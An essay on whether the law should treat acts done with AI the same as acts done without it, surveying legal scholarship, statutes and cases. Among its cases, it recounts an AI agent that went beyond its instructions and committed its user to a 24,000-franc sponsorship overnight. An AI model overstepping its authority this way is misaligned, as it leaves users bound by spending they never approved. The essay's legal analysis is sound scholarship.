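# Should the law judge an act done with AI as it judges the same act done without it?

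## The principle and the legal ideas it depends on

Under the equal-treatment principle, an act done with artificial intelligence (AI) should have the same legal status as the same act done without it. This is a proposal about what the law should be, and existing law follows it in some fields but not in others. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott defends a closely related principle, which he calls AI legal neutrality, and the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended part of it to the US Congress.

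The principle combines two rules. Under the no-exemption rule, whatever is unlawful without AI stays unlawful with AI. Khan (2024), then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, stated this rule as "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Under the no-added-burden rule, whatever is lawful without AI stays lawful with AI and carries no extra legal duties. For example, a law that let people publish cartoons made with AI but required a label on each one would break the no-added-burden rule, because nobody has to label a cartoon drawn in ink.

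A person can accept either rule and reject the other, because they cover different acts. "If it is unlawful without AI, it is unlawful with AI" applies only to acts that are unlawful without AI, and the other rule applies only to acts that are lawful without it. California legislators have put forward measures that fit both positions. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars a defendant in a civil suit who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This statute applies the no-exemption rule on its own. Its supporters wrote in a letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), that the bill promotes safety "without regulating AI". In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) pairs it with a second California statute, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models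 to keep safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A legislator who favours both statutes accepts the no-exemption rule and rejects the other.

The opposite combination is also possible, since someone could support a partial exemption from liability for harm from AI while opposing every new duty on people who use it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of that bill, also describes SB 813, a bill then pending that would have created such an exemption. Under SB 813, courts would have presumed no liability for harm from an AI system that a private certifying body had approved, but plaintiffs could have rebutted that presumption.

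### Three cases

Suppose a bookkeeper forges an invoice from a supplier that does not exist, and the employer pays it. This is fraud whether the bookkeeper typed the invoice or asked a chatbot to draft it, because either way there is a false document, an intention to deceive and a loss. The case involves only the no-exemption rule, which hardly anyone objects to.

If a satirist's pencil drawing of a prime minister as a walrus is a lawful parody, the principle makes the same picture lawful when the satirist uses an image model, with no licence or label required. This reasoning depends on a human comparator, which is the act we imagine a person doing without AI and compare with the act done with AI. The comparator for the walrus is easy to find. If the satirist had instead used the model to make a realistic picture of the prime minister taking a bribe, and passed it off as a photograph, a pencil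 parody would be the wrong comparator. A doctored photograph would be closer, and the law might treat it quite differently from a parody.

The last case is harder. Someone reads a stranger's public posts and notes where the stranger works and which gym they go to. This is unpleasant, but we will assume it is lawful. Now someone has an AI system do the same for a million strangers and keeps the results in a searchable file. Each of these million acts is lawful on its own, so the principle makes the whole lawful. Many people will hesitate to accept that. They object to the file as a whole, since no single entry does much damage.

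Saubestre (2026), in *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, makes a version of this objection. She compares a landlord who rejects one applicant after a background check, a human decision with human limits, to one who uses AI to screen thousands of applications at once. If the AI uses historical data that reflect past discrimination, it can produce a pattern that nobody would tolerate if they could see it whole. US law already prohibits much housing discrimination, so the no-exemption rule covers that part of her example. Her remaining point is that scale can hide the pattern and leave each applicant with almost no way to challenge it.

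A defender of the principle can reply by comparing the million profiles with the same work done by hand in a large office of clerks. If the clerks' work is lawful but shouldn't be, the fault lies in the old law, and a ban on mass profiling by any method would treat clerks and AI alike. I think this reply succeeds as a matter of logic.

 It has a price, though: the law has to change because AI made the conduct cheap, even if the new statute never mentions AI.

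### What makes conduct unlawful

Whether two acts are "the same" in law depends on more than what a bystander would see. A legal wrong usually has four parts: an act or a failure to act, a fault, a harm, and a person who must answer for it. Some wrongs need fewer. Perjury, for instance, requires no proof that anybody lost anything. But the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that in England and Wales a speaker can be convicted of perjury only if they knew, or at least believed, that their testimony was untrue.

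An act can be a crime, a tort, or both. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money.

Fault means the state of mind or lack of care that a law requires for liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains the main grades of fault using the example of a glass on a crowded rooftop after a baseball game. A patron who throws the glass to hit a rival fan acts purposefully. One who drops it on the crowd, practically certain that it will hit somebody but not trying to hit anyone, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge despite being aware of a substantial risk that it will fall acts recklessly. One who leaves it there without thinking of the risk, when a reasonable person would have thought of it, acts negligently.

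The reckless patron and the negligent patron make the same movement, and the same glass hits the same person. They differ only in their awareness, which can determine whether a crime occurred. So a person who uses AI may cause the same result as someone who acted unlawfully without it, but lack the fault that made the other person's act unlawful. The equal-treatment principle allows a court to consider that difference, because a person who did the same thing by hand without the required fault would also escape liability.

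Negligence is also the name of a tort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

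The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot built to recognise people and avoid hurting them. The robot passes an enormous number of tests without harming anyone, but then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Even if the makers argue that they could not have foreseen this, the injury may count as foreseeable, because in English law even a very small risk can be foreseeable and nobody needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism. But a negligence claim still fails if the makers took all reasonable precautions, because they then breached no duty.

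That outcome is not necessarily an exemption for AI, because a careful human cleaner who injured a child in a freak accident might owe nothing either. The Law Commission calls situations in which no person is liable for what an AI system does "liability gaps", and it points out that not every harm leads to liability among humans. A gap violates the no-exemption rule only if somebody would have been liable for the comparable human act.

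The infant's family might do better under strict liability, which requires no fault. The standard example is liability for a defective product. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. One reason courts give is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injures. Strict liability removes one difficulty for the equal-treatment principle, because the court does not have to look for a state of mind. The court must still decide whether an AI system is a product and whether this one was defective.

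The remaining part is the responsible person. An AI system cannot be that person because, as *Operational Agency* (2026) describes it, current law treats AI as property, with no rights or duties and therefore no liability of its own. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that it "makes no difference" whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. This reasoning applies the no-exemption rule, using an ordinary web page as the comparator.

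### Liability afterwards and duties beforehand

Law can control a risk before or after it causes harm. Tort law mostly acts afterwards, by making someone pay for the harm. Other laws impose requirements beforehand, such as licences, tests and inspections. Road traffic law does both, since a driver needs a licence to drive and may owe damages after a crash.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the full harm, whether they might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability gives a company little incentive to reduce risk if it would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims, or if they could never trace it. Regulation works badly when the regulator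 knows too little about the risk. Using a formal model, Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using both is generally better for society than relying on either alone.

Most disputes about the no-added-burden rule concern duties imposed before any harm occurs. The rule leaves existing duties alone. A doctor needs a medical licence with or without a diagnostic model, and the no-exemption rule keeps that requirement in place. The no-added-burden rule excludes a new duty that applies only because the doctor used AI. On Shavell's analysis, the case for such a duty depends on whether AI in fact makes harms larger than the responsible party can pay for, or harder to trace. If it does, there is a reason to give up the no-added-burden rule while keeping the no-exemption rule. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) supplies a consideration on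 the other side. AI systems often behave in ways that become visible only in use, so rules that depend on predicting harm will miss some of it, and remedies after the event remain necessary.

### Developers, deployers and users

An act done with AI usually involves several people or companies. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it in a product or service, and the user directs it. In the invoice case, one company might have trained the model, another might sell it as an accounting assistant, and the bookkeeper typed the request. A single company can hold more than one of these roles, and many more parties can be involved. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnostic system for which a healthcare provider hires a contractor, the contractor adapts another firm's model, and a specialist company prepares the data. If a patient comes to harm, the provider probably owed that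 patient a duty of care, but it is much less clear whether the others did.

The vocabulary varies between legal systems. The EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that only uses a diagnostic tool is therefore a deployer under the Act, though it may be a user in the sense above.

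The principle applies to each party's own conduct, so their roles matter. The bookkeeper is compared with a forger, but the developer forged nothing and might be better compared with a company that sells word processors. English law probably reaches a similar result. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports on a non-binding statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge. The taskforce concluded that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse that they could and should have prevented. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

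### Assistance and delegation

These legal ideas are easiest to apply when AI assists a person who stays in charge. Yao contrasts asking a model to draft an email with telling an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The person who asked for the email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The person who asked for the flight may take no further part while the agent compares airlines, enters the payment details and completes the purchase.

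The principle is clearest for uses like the email, because without the AI the same person would still be making the same decision to send the same words. When an agent acts, removing the AI may leave no human decision to compare. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the search for an opening, but he never decided to buy a sponsorship.

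One could compare the agent with an employee, whose employer is generally liable for wrongs committed in the course of the job, or with an independent contractor, who chooses the methods and whose client is generally not liable. Yao prefers the contractor comparison for cases like this one. Because both comparisons are with humans but can lead to opposite results for the user, the principle of treating AI "the same" does not settle the case.

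Delegation can also leave victims with nobody to pursue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the responsible person may disclaim conduct they neither directed nor foresaw, or that nobody may be able to identify a responsible person, perhaps because the company that deployed the agent has dissolved. AB 316 deals with part of the first problem, but does not help when there is no one to sue. It removes autonomy as a defence in itself, though the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A user in Heyneman's position who was sued in California could not simply blame the agent, but could still argue that nobody would have expected it to spend the money.

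Anyone who applies the principle to a real dispute has to decide which human act to compare with the act done with AI. They also have to decide whose state of mind counts when a developer, a deployer and a user each contributed but none of them chose the final step. Where AI has multiplied an act that used to occur only in small numbers, they must also decide whether the scale changes how the law should judge it.

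## The case for equal treatment and the objections to it

People argued about equal treatment for the internet long before they argued about it for AI, and many of the arguments have carried over. Easterbrook (1996), a US federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he explained that many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But someone who read every case about kicks would still not understand tort law, and even a future horse trader would do better to study property, torts and commercial transactions in general. He wanted lawmakers to treat computer networks the same way, by developing sound intellectual property law and then applying it to networks.

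Two of Easterbrook's reasons come up again with AI. The first is that lawyers understand new technology badly and predict it worse. He expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date within five years, if not five months. The second is that computers had made copying cheaper, which he thought might justify more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

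Easterbrook's own account of copyright's origins counts against the second reason. He traces copyright law to a political demand that arose after Gutenberg invented movable type, which also made copying cheaper. Cheaper copying has therefore led to a new body of law at least once. Easterbrook himself asked for some new law, including property rights in internet domain names, which he would have sold at auction.

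Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that general rules often depend on facts about the physical world. A shop may not sell pornography to a child, and the rule works fairly well because the shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, even one in disguise. In 1999 a website's operator could not easily tell a child from an adult, so the same prohibition achieved much less online. His other example concerned privacy. If an employee followed you round a shop and timed how long you looked at each shelf, you would notice, and you could leave. A website could record the same information without your noticing, so you had no chance to refuse.

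Lessig drew a general model from these examples, in which law is one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, market prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the software. A change in architecture can weaken a law even if its text stays the same. To restore the protection of children, he sketched a statute under which browsers would offer a "kids-mode" that signals to websites that the user is a minor. Websites would then have to block harmful material from those users, a duty quite like none that shops have.

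"Treating the internet the same" could mean keeping the same rules or keeping the same protection, and a legislature sometimes has to choose between them. The equal-treatment principle, which concerns the legal status of acts, favours keeping the same rules. Anyone who cares more about the protection has a reason to depart from the principle whenever AI removes a practical obstacle that an old rule depended on.

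### Technology neutrality

Governments mostly settled this question with slogans. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, the internet lawyer Smith recalls that UK ministers constantly repeated that what is illegal offline should be illegal online, or that laws should be technology-neutral. He treats the two as closely related, but they differ in an important way. The first is the internet's version of the no-exemption rule, and it leaves a government free to add duties for conduct that is lawful offline. The UK government proposed to do so in its 2019 white paper, with a duty of care for online platforms that reached some lawful content. Smith called the government's paper a significant departure from equivalence between online and offline, but it was consistent with the first slogan, which never said that what is legal offline should be legal online.

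"Technology neutrality" is vaguer. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that supporters used the term in several different senses, and he questioned whether it achieved what legislators wanted. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a reviewer of his later work called the related slogan about online and offline law a near cliché. One ambiguity matters a good deal for AI, because a rule can name no technology and still have very unequal effects. A rule that every car on the road must have a licensed driver does not mention software, yet it keeps driverless cars off the road.

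Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a trade-off. Abstract wording lasts longer, but people are less sure what it requires. For example, everyone knows how to comply with a statute that requires a signature in ink, but the statute fails once people start to sign contracts online. If it instead requires a reliable sign of the signer's consent, it will survive the change, but for some years nobody will know whether a typed name is enough. Koops recommends that legislators combine abstract rules with concrete ones and review them periodically. The slogan of technology neutrality has still kept its appeal, and Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, finds it in both the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act.

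Technology neutrality is mainly advice about how to write laws, while the equal-treatment principle is a claim about which acts should be lawful. The two often support the same laws. For example, a ban on mass profiling that covered clerks and computers alike would satisfy both.

### Abbott's AI legal neutrality

AI raised a further problem because software began to do work that only people had done. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott responds with AI legal neutrality, the principle that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". The principle is meant to benefit people rather than AI, by letting humans and machines compete on their merits at the same task. Abbott writes that AI has no humanlike consciousness or interests, and he does not argue for giving it rights or legal personhood.

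Abbott's clearest example is tax. A US employer pays taxes on a worker's wages but not on a chatbot. If a chatbot costs the retailer Sephora slightly more than an employee before tax, it may still cost less after tax, which gives Sephora a reason to automate even though the chatbot is worse value. The government also loses money, since by his figures taxes on income and employment supply almost 90% of US federal revenue. He would tax labour less and corporate profits and capital gains more. He thinks a tax on AI itself would probably be complicated and might penalise businesses that really are more productive with fewer workers.

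Accident law is biased the other way, against automation. A human driver who hits a child is normally liable only if negligent, but the maker of a defective product is liable however careful it was. Abbott objects that this makes automation more expensive even where it would save lives. He would make the manufacturer of a driverless car liable if a person driving the same way would have been negligent. Once machines almost never crash, he would hold human drivers to the machines' standard. A driver who could not stop at night for a child who ran into the road probably owes nothing today, but would be liable under this "reasonable robot" standard if an AI could have stopped.

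The book also covers invention and punishment. Abbott would allow patents on inventions that AI generates. His reasons for not making AI personally liable for accidents also seem to apply to punishment: AI is property, it has no money, and the threat of liability does not influence it as it influences people.

Abbott treats neutrality only as a default, and he says it should not undermine transparency or accountability. A human miner might be more efficient than a machine in a dangerous mine, but safety could justify automating the work. An AI might be more efficient at choosing military targets, yet there could be good reasons not to let it decide who dies.

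Abbott's principle differs from equal treatment because it compares what an AI does with what a human does, whereas equal treatment compares a person who has AI with the same person without it. A special tax on AI could make the law more neutral in Abbott's sense, if it cancelled the tax advantage of using machines, which incur no wage taxes. But it would break the no-added-burden rule, because a business would owe it only for using AI. Product liability already applies to cars with or without AI, so a court that applies it to a driverless car adds no burden specific to AI. Abbott would still change it, because he compares the driverless car with a human driver rather than with an ordinary car.

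### Whether the tool changes the wrong

One argument for equal treatment is that the law exists to protect people against certain harms, and that the tool somebody uses does not change the harm. If both claims are true, the tool should not change the legal result.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the fullest recent version of this argument. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for general law over statutes written for particular technologies. If a robber takes your property, he writes, it does not matter whether the robber used a sword or a 3D-printed gun. The wrong lies in frightening you and taking what is yours. He applies the same reasoning to "dark patterns", web designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown timer for a sale that never ends or a subscription hidden behind a pre-ticked box. The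 argument works well here, because US consumer law already prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts" whether the seller deceives by speech, in print or with a button.

But much of the law deals with risk rather than harm that has already occurred. A drunk driver who hurts nobody has still committed an offence. If the law may act on risk, tools matter, because some are more dangerous than others. Most countries restrict guns more tightly than kitchen knives, although a robber can use either. Dickinson's robber example shows that the victim should recover the same property whichever weapon the robber used, but not that the state should regulate the sale of both weapons in the same way. The argument therefore supports equal liability after a wrong much better than it supports the no-added-burden rule, which also excludes special precautions.

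A tool can change the harm as well. In Lessig's shop, the owner gets the same information about the customer's interests whether an employee or software collects it, but only the employee is visible, which leaves the customer free to walk out. AI may also make an old harm much larger by making it easier to repeat. A defender of equal treatment can answer, as with the million profiles, that legislators should then prohibit the conduct by any method, but can then no longer claim that the new tool required no new law.

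The use of AI can leave an injury unchanged but alter the victim's chance of proving a claim. Dickinson imagines an autonomous truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its navigation system has misclassified stopped cars as background scenery. Nobody can trace the error to a particular decision by a programmer. He lists several ways existing law could respond. Courts could leave the loss where it falls and let people insure against it, impose strict liability, or apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a court let the claims go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug. A more recent proposal, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an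 AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and machines that do the same task.

Dickinson counts all these options as general law adapting to new facts. Strict liability would be discrimination by Abbott's standard if human drivers were still liable only for negligence. Both favour neutrality, but Dickinson wants to keep established legal doctrine and does not much mind which branch of it a court uses. Abbott wants equal results for humans and machines, and is willing to change doctrine to get them. Someone who says only that "existing law is enough" has not chosen between these positions.

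### Treating like cases alike

Another argument depends on fairness. The law should treat like cases alike, and two people who do the same thing are like cases even if only one of them uses AI.

Fairness is a better argument for the equal-treatment principle than for Abbott's, because the equal-treatment principle compares two people, whereas Abbott's compares a person with an AI, which has no grounds to complain of unfairness. Suppose someone with dyslexia drafts letters to the council with a chatbot, and a neighbour writes equally good letters unaided. If the law required a warning label only on the letters drafted with the chatbot, the person with dyslexia could reasonably complain of unfairness.

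Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that like cases deserve like treatment. The second premise, about which cases are alike, is easier to attack. In *The Relational Robot*, a commentary on Abbott's book, Craig (2022) asks whether the law can shape what AI displaces and what damage it does. The title suggests that apparently equal cases can differ in the relationships between the people involved. Suppose a patient writes to a therapist every evening, and the therapist starts letting a model answer without telling the patient. The replies may be just as good as before, but comparing them leaves out the relationship. The patient was confiding in a person who owed them attention and confidentiality, and the words were only part of what that person provided.

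This criticism does more damage to a principle that compares machines with people than to one that compares people with each other. Under the equal-treatment principle, the therapist keeps every professional duty and, because of the no-exemption rule, cannot blame the model for a breach. A defender can also say that handing over the correspondence changed the act, so the principle does not require the law to treat the two therapists alike. That answer is sound, but it makes the principle depend on a prior judgment about which relationships matter, and we cannot derive that judgment from the maxim about like cases.

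In *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, the last chapter of his book, Abbott (2020) answers several likely criticisms. One is that neutrality matters only if AI becomes better than people at most things. He argues that it matters either way, and his tax example supports this because an employer can choose a mediocre chatbot over a person for its tax advantage. He also argues that the law should not hold back AI merely to protect those who compete with it. To the criticism that the principle is incoherent, he replies that policymakers can apply it even though it sometimes lets the law treat AI and people differently and sometimes conflicts with other aims of regulation. He also argues that suitable legal frameworks can manage the dangers of AI.

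The reply about coherence succeeds because a default can allow exceptions without contradicting itself, but allowing them makes the principle weaker. "Treat them the same unless there is a good reason not to" mostly determines who has to give a reason. Under it, a legislator who wants a special rule for AI must give one, but it remains open whether a protected relationship, a hidden risk or a lost job is reason enough. The objection about relationships could even count as a good reason under Abbott's scheme. People could still disagree about how often such reasons arise and whether equal treatment is the right default.

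The old law was written by people who took human limits for granted, so applying it unchanged is not neutral, though defenders of equal treatment tend to assume it is. Abbott himself warns that laws made for human actors often have unintended and harmful effects once machines start to act like people. Unchanged law can hold back a new technology or favour it. The rule that every car needs a licensed driver is based on the assumption that only people can drive, so it shuts out a machine that might drive more safely. The rule against selling pornography to children depends on sellers being able to see their customers, so in practice a website can escape it more easily than a shop can.

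A legislature that leaves such rules alone keeps whatever advantage or handicap the old assumptions happen to give people who use AI, so it isn't neutral between them and people who don't. This objection removes the presumption that a law is fair because it hasn't changed. It does not prove that AI needs special statutes, since the legislature could instead rewrite the general rule, for instance by requiring every vehicle to pass the same driving test whether a person or a machine steers it.

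### What legislators know and what courts can do

The third argument is that courts should fit old law to a new technology while the legislature waits. Legislators cannot foresee how the technology will develop or what people will do with it. Courts need less foresight, because they decide one dispute at a time after the facts are known.

Dickinson bases the first premise on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the knowledge a planner needs exists only in pieces scattered among many people. To write good rules for autonomous vehicles, legislators would need to understand sensors and machine learning. They would also need to know how much risk people in each town accept, how they trade safety against convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Dickinson thinks nobody could gather this local knowledge, even with AI to help, because people often do not know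 their own preferences until they have to choose.

Dickinson adds a history of bad predictions. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a US Senate subcommittee held hearings. Publishers, afraid of government regulation, adopted a code that for decades restricted what American comics could show. Dickinson finds the same sequence of wonder, fear and restriction after the printing press and the novel appeared. These episodes show that alarm about new media is a poor guide, but not how often it is wrong, because he doesn't compare them with cases where early regulation prevented harm or its absence allowed it.

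Ignorance of a technology's total effect is a good reason not to regulate all of it at once, but a weaker reason not to regulate one use whose danger is already fairly clear. Dickinson observes that after a century of research we still do not know whether moderate drinking is good for us, and asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI. But legislators could prohibit drunk driving without settling the question about moderate drinking, because they needed to know only that drunk drivers kill people.

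Courts can adapt old law without a new statute. Leenes, a professor of regulation by technology at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court extended an existing provision to cover electricity. The court reasoned that the provision was meant to protect an owner's assets, and that electricity resembles other assets because it has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. In the United States, courts have gradually extended conversion, the tort of wrongly taking or keeping someone's property, and Dickinson cites a 2007 New York decision that applied it to digital property.

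Letting courts adapt the law has its own problems, however. When a court stretches a criminal provision, the defendant may have had little warning that the conduct was criminal. A civil court must wait until somebody sues, and Shavell pointed out that some harms never lead to a suit. A large company can also settle the cases it expects to lose, which leaves the law unclear for the next victim. Dickinson is right that a judge sees details of a dispute that a legislator can only imagine, but the judge sees only disputes that reach court and usually hears only from the two sides.

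Dickinson also allows courts considerable freedom to invent new rules. In the middle of the twentieth century, US courts developed strict product liability because it was difficult to prove a manufacturer's negligence. Dickinson presents this as evidence that the common law, the law that judges build up through their decisions, can cope with new problems, but strict liability was also a large change in what manufacturers owed. If courts did something similar for AI alone, they would add a legal burden just as a statute would. So the argument about knowledge shows which institution should act first, but not that people who use AI should carry no extra duties.

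### Incumbents, obsolete statutes and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The last argument is that if legislators wrote special laws for AI, large companies would shape them to suit themselves, and the laws would then go out of date while remaining in force. If both predictions are right, even a statute with a good aim may do more harm than no statute.

Dickinson supports the first prediction with the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that an industry tends to gain control of the rules that govern it. A company has much more at stake in a rule than any single voter and knows more about the technology than the regulator does. His main example is California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill before voters could approve the initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists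 and industry insiders. The state's own assessment expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of compliance. Similarly, after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

These examples show a real danger, but naming a technology does not cause it. The California act governs businesses that collect personal information, whether or not they use AI, so the industry shaped a fairly general law. Dickinson himself says that the act meaningfully expanded people's rights. Legislators can also reduce the burden on small firms by limiting a duty to large ones, as SB 53 does by covering only developers of the most advanced models. Companies can seek special exemptions as well as special duties. Dickinson criticises Section 230, a 1996 US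 statute that protects online businesses, but not offline ones, from many lawsuits over what their users write. If capture is a reason to distrust special rules, we should distrust rules that favour an industry at least as much as rules that burden it.

A related worry is selective enforcement. Dickinson argues that because officials cannot pursue every violation, a new statute gives them a new chance to pick on people they dislike or on targets that make headlines. That is plausible, but the general laws he prefers offer the same opportunity. A ban on "unfair or deceptive acts" leaves an agency a lot of room to choose its targets, possibly more than a narrow statute on AI would.

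Dickinson uses elevators to show how technology statutes go out of date. Early US laws specified the strength of ropes and the qualifications of operators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, and New York prohibited women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. These rules look foolish now, and women objected to the New York rule at the time, complaining that its real purpose was to exclude them from the job. But other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson does not show whether the laws as a whole saved lives or delayed improvements, so the example is better evidence of how detailed rules age than of whether the public would have been better off without them.

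His fuller case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986 with skilled intruders in mind, when few people used computers at work. The act prohibited unauthorised access to certain government systems and "exceeding authorized access" to them. By the end of 1996 Congress had extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet, and private parties could sue under it. Computers then became common at work, and smartphones became common too. Since most employers had rules about how staff could use work computers, an employee who checked personal email at work had arguably exceeded authorised access. Companies began to use the act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could threaten heavy penalties for minor misconduct.

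The US Supreme Court did not address the problem until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer who had permission to search a database of licence plates for his work had searched it for personal reasons. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. On its reading, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information they were not entitled to obtain, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would make it a crime to embellish a dating profile. The dissenting justices objected that the majority was reading a 1980s statute in light of how people used computers in 2021.

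Dickinson takes this history as a warning against statutes aimed at new technology, and in one respect the warning applies strongly to AI. The act became so broad largely because what it regulated became ordinary. If a legislature now attached duties to any "use of AI", the statute might at first cover a few unusual systems but eventually cover every letter written in a word processor with a built-in assistant. The no-added-burden rule would prevent that.

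The history of "exceeding authorized access" fits Dickinson's wider theory less neatly. He recommends flexible standards over precise rules for technologies that change quickly, because precise rules become outdated. But this phrase caused trouble because it was not precise enough. A narrower statute, limited to people who break through a password or another technical barrier, might have lasted better. The courts eventually read the phrase more narrowly, but that took thirty-five years, and many people faced charges or lawsuits in the meantime. The case study also does not show that the general law of 1986 could have dealt with hackers on its own.

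Koops's proposal of periodic review addresses the same weakness while keeping some special rules. A legislature could put its aim in a general statute, leave the technical details to regulations, and make those regulations expire unless renewed. Dickinson would doubt that this works. US agencies must carry out elaborate analyses and prepare for legal challenges, which already takes so long that a rule may be obsolete before it takes effect. An expiry date would at least get rid of old rules, but it would not speed up new ones, and every renewal would give the lobbyists another opportunity to influence the rules.

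Even Dickinson accepts that new technology "very often" needs new law, although he adds that courts usually need only to clarify how the old law applies. He thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", and that innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. This is a presumption that evidence can overcome, much like Abbott's default, but how much evidence to demand remains open. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when the first injuries are small and the people responsible can pay for them, but much less sense when the first injury could be enormous or irreversible, because any lesson from it would come too late for the people already hurt.

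## Which human act is the right comparison

To apply the equal-treatment principle, a court has to describe what the person would have been doing without AI. Several descriptions are often reasonable, and the choice between them can decide the case.

Suppose a tenant in New York receives an eviction notice and shows it to a chatbot. The chatbot tells her the notice gives her too little time and drafts an answer for her to file in court.

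She could have done this alone by reading the statute in a library, noticing the mistake and writing the answer by hand. She needs no licence to argue her own case, so on this comparison nobody has done anything wrong.

The tenant could also have hired a lawyer. That is equally lawful, but a lawyer must have a licence and keep her secrets, and may have to compensate her for careless advice. She can reasonably expect confidentiality and perhaps compensation if we compare the chatbot to a lawyer, but she can't expect compensation if we compare using it to doing her own research in a library, where any mistakes would be her own.

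A tenant with a thousand hired clerks could have them read every eviction case her landlord had ever filed, and she could then raise every objection that had ever worked. Hiring them would be lawful, but no ordinary tenant could afford to, so courts have never had to cope with many tenants who prepare like this.

Finally, the chatbot could resemble a stranger outside the courthouse who has no law degree and sells tenants advice about their notices. New York prohibits people from practising law without admission to the bar, so the stranger may well be breaking the law. A tenant who buys the advice is not breaking the law, and she is the victim if the advice is wrong.

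Asking whose conduct the law is judging removes part of the difficulty. The tenant's conduct is much like writing her answer in the library. The company that runs the chatbot is not representing itself in court, so it should be compared with someone else, perhaps the lawyer, the stranger or the publisher of a self-help book on housing law.

One way to choose among these comparisons is to ask why the law treats the human act as it does, and whether that reason still applies when AI is involved. One reason to stop the stranger from advising tenants is that tenants can't easily tell good legal advice from bad, and nobody has checked whether the stranger can either. The same is true of an untested chatbot. A book is different because it gives every reader the same general information and leaves them to apply it, whereas this chatbot read the tenant's notice and told her what was wrong with it.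 The stranger is therefore the closer comparison for a question about unlicensed advice, but might not be for a question about who may read the conversation later, because licensing and confidentiality exist for different reasons.

### O'Keefe's Fictive and Actual Approaches

So far the law has been judging people and companies. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties* (O'Keefe, 2025) considers how an AI agent's own acts could be legal or illegal. *Law-Following AI*, a longer article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal instructions. But an agent has no legal duties, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to follow the law.

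Under what O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, an AI agent is said to have broken the law if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. This is only a convenient way of speaking, because the agent had no legal duties. Under the Actual Approach, the law places duties on the agent, though it need not give the agent any rights. An agent could then literally violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

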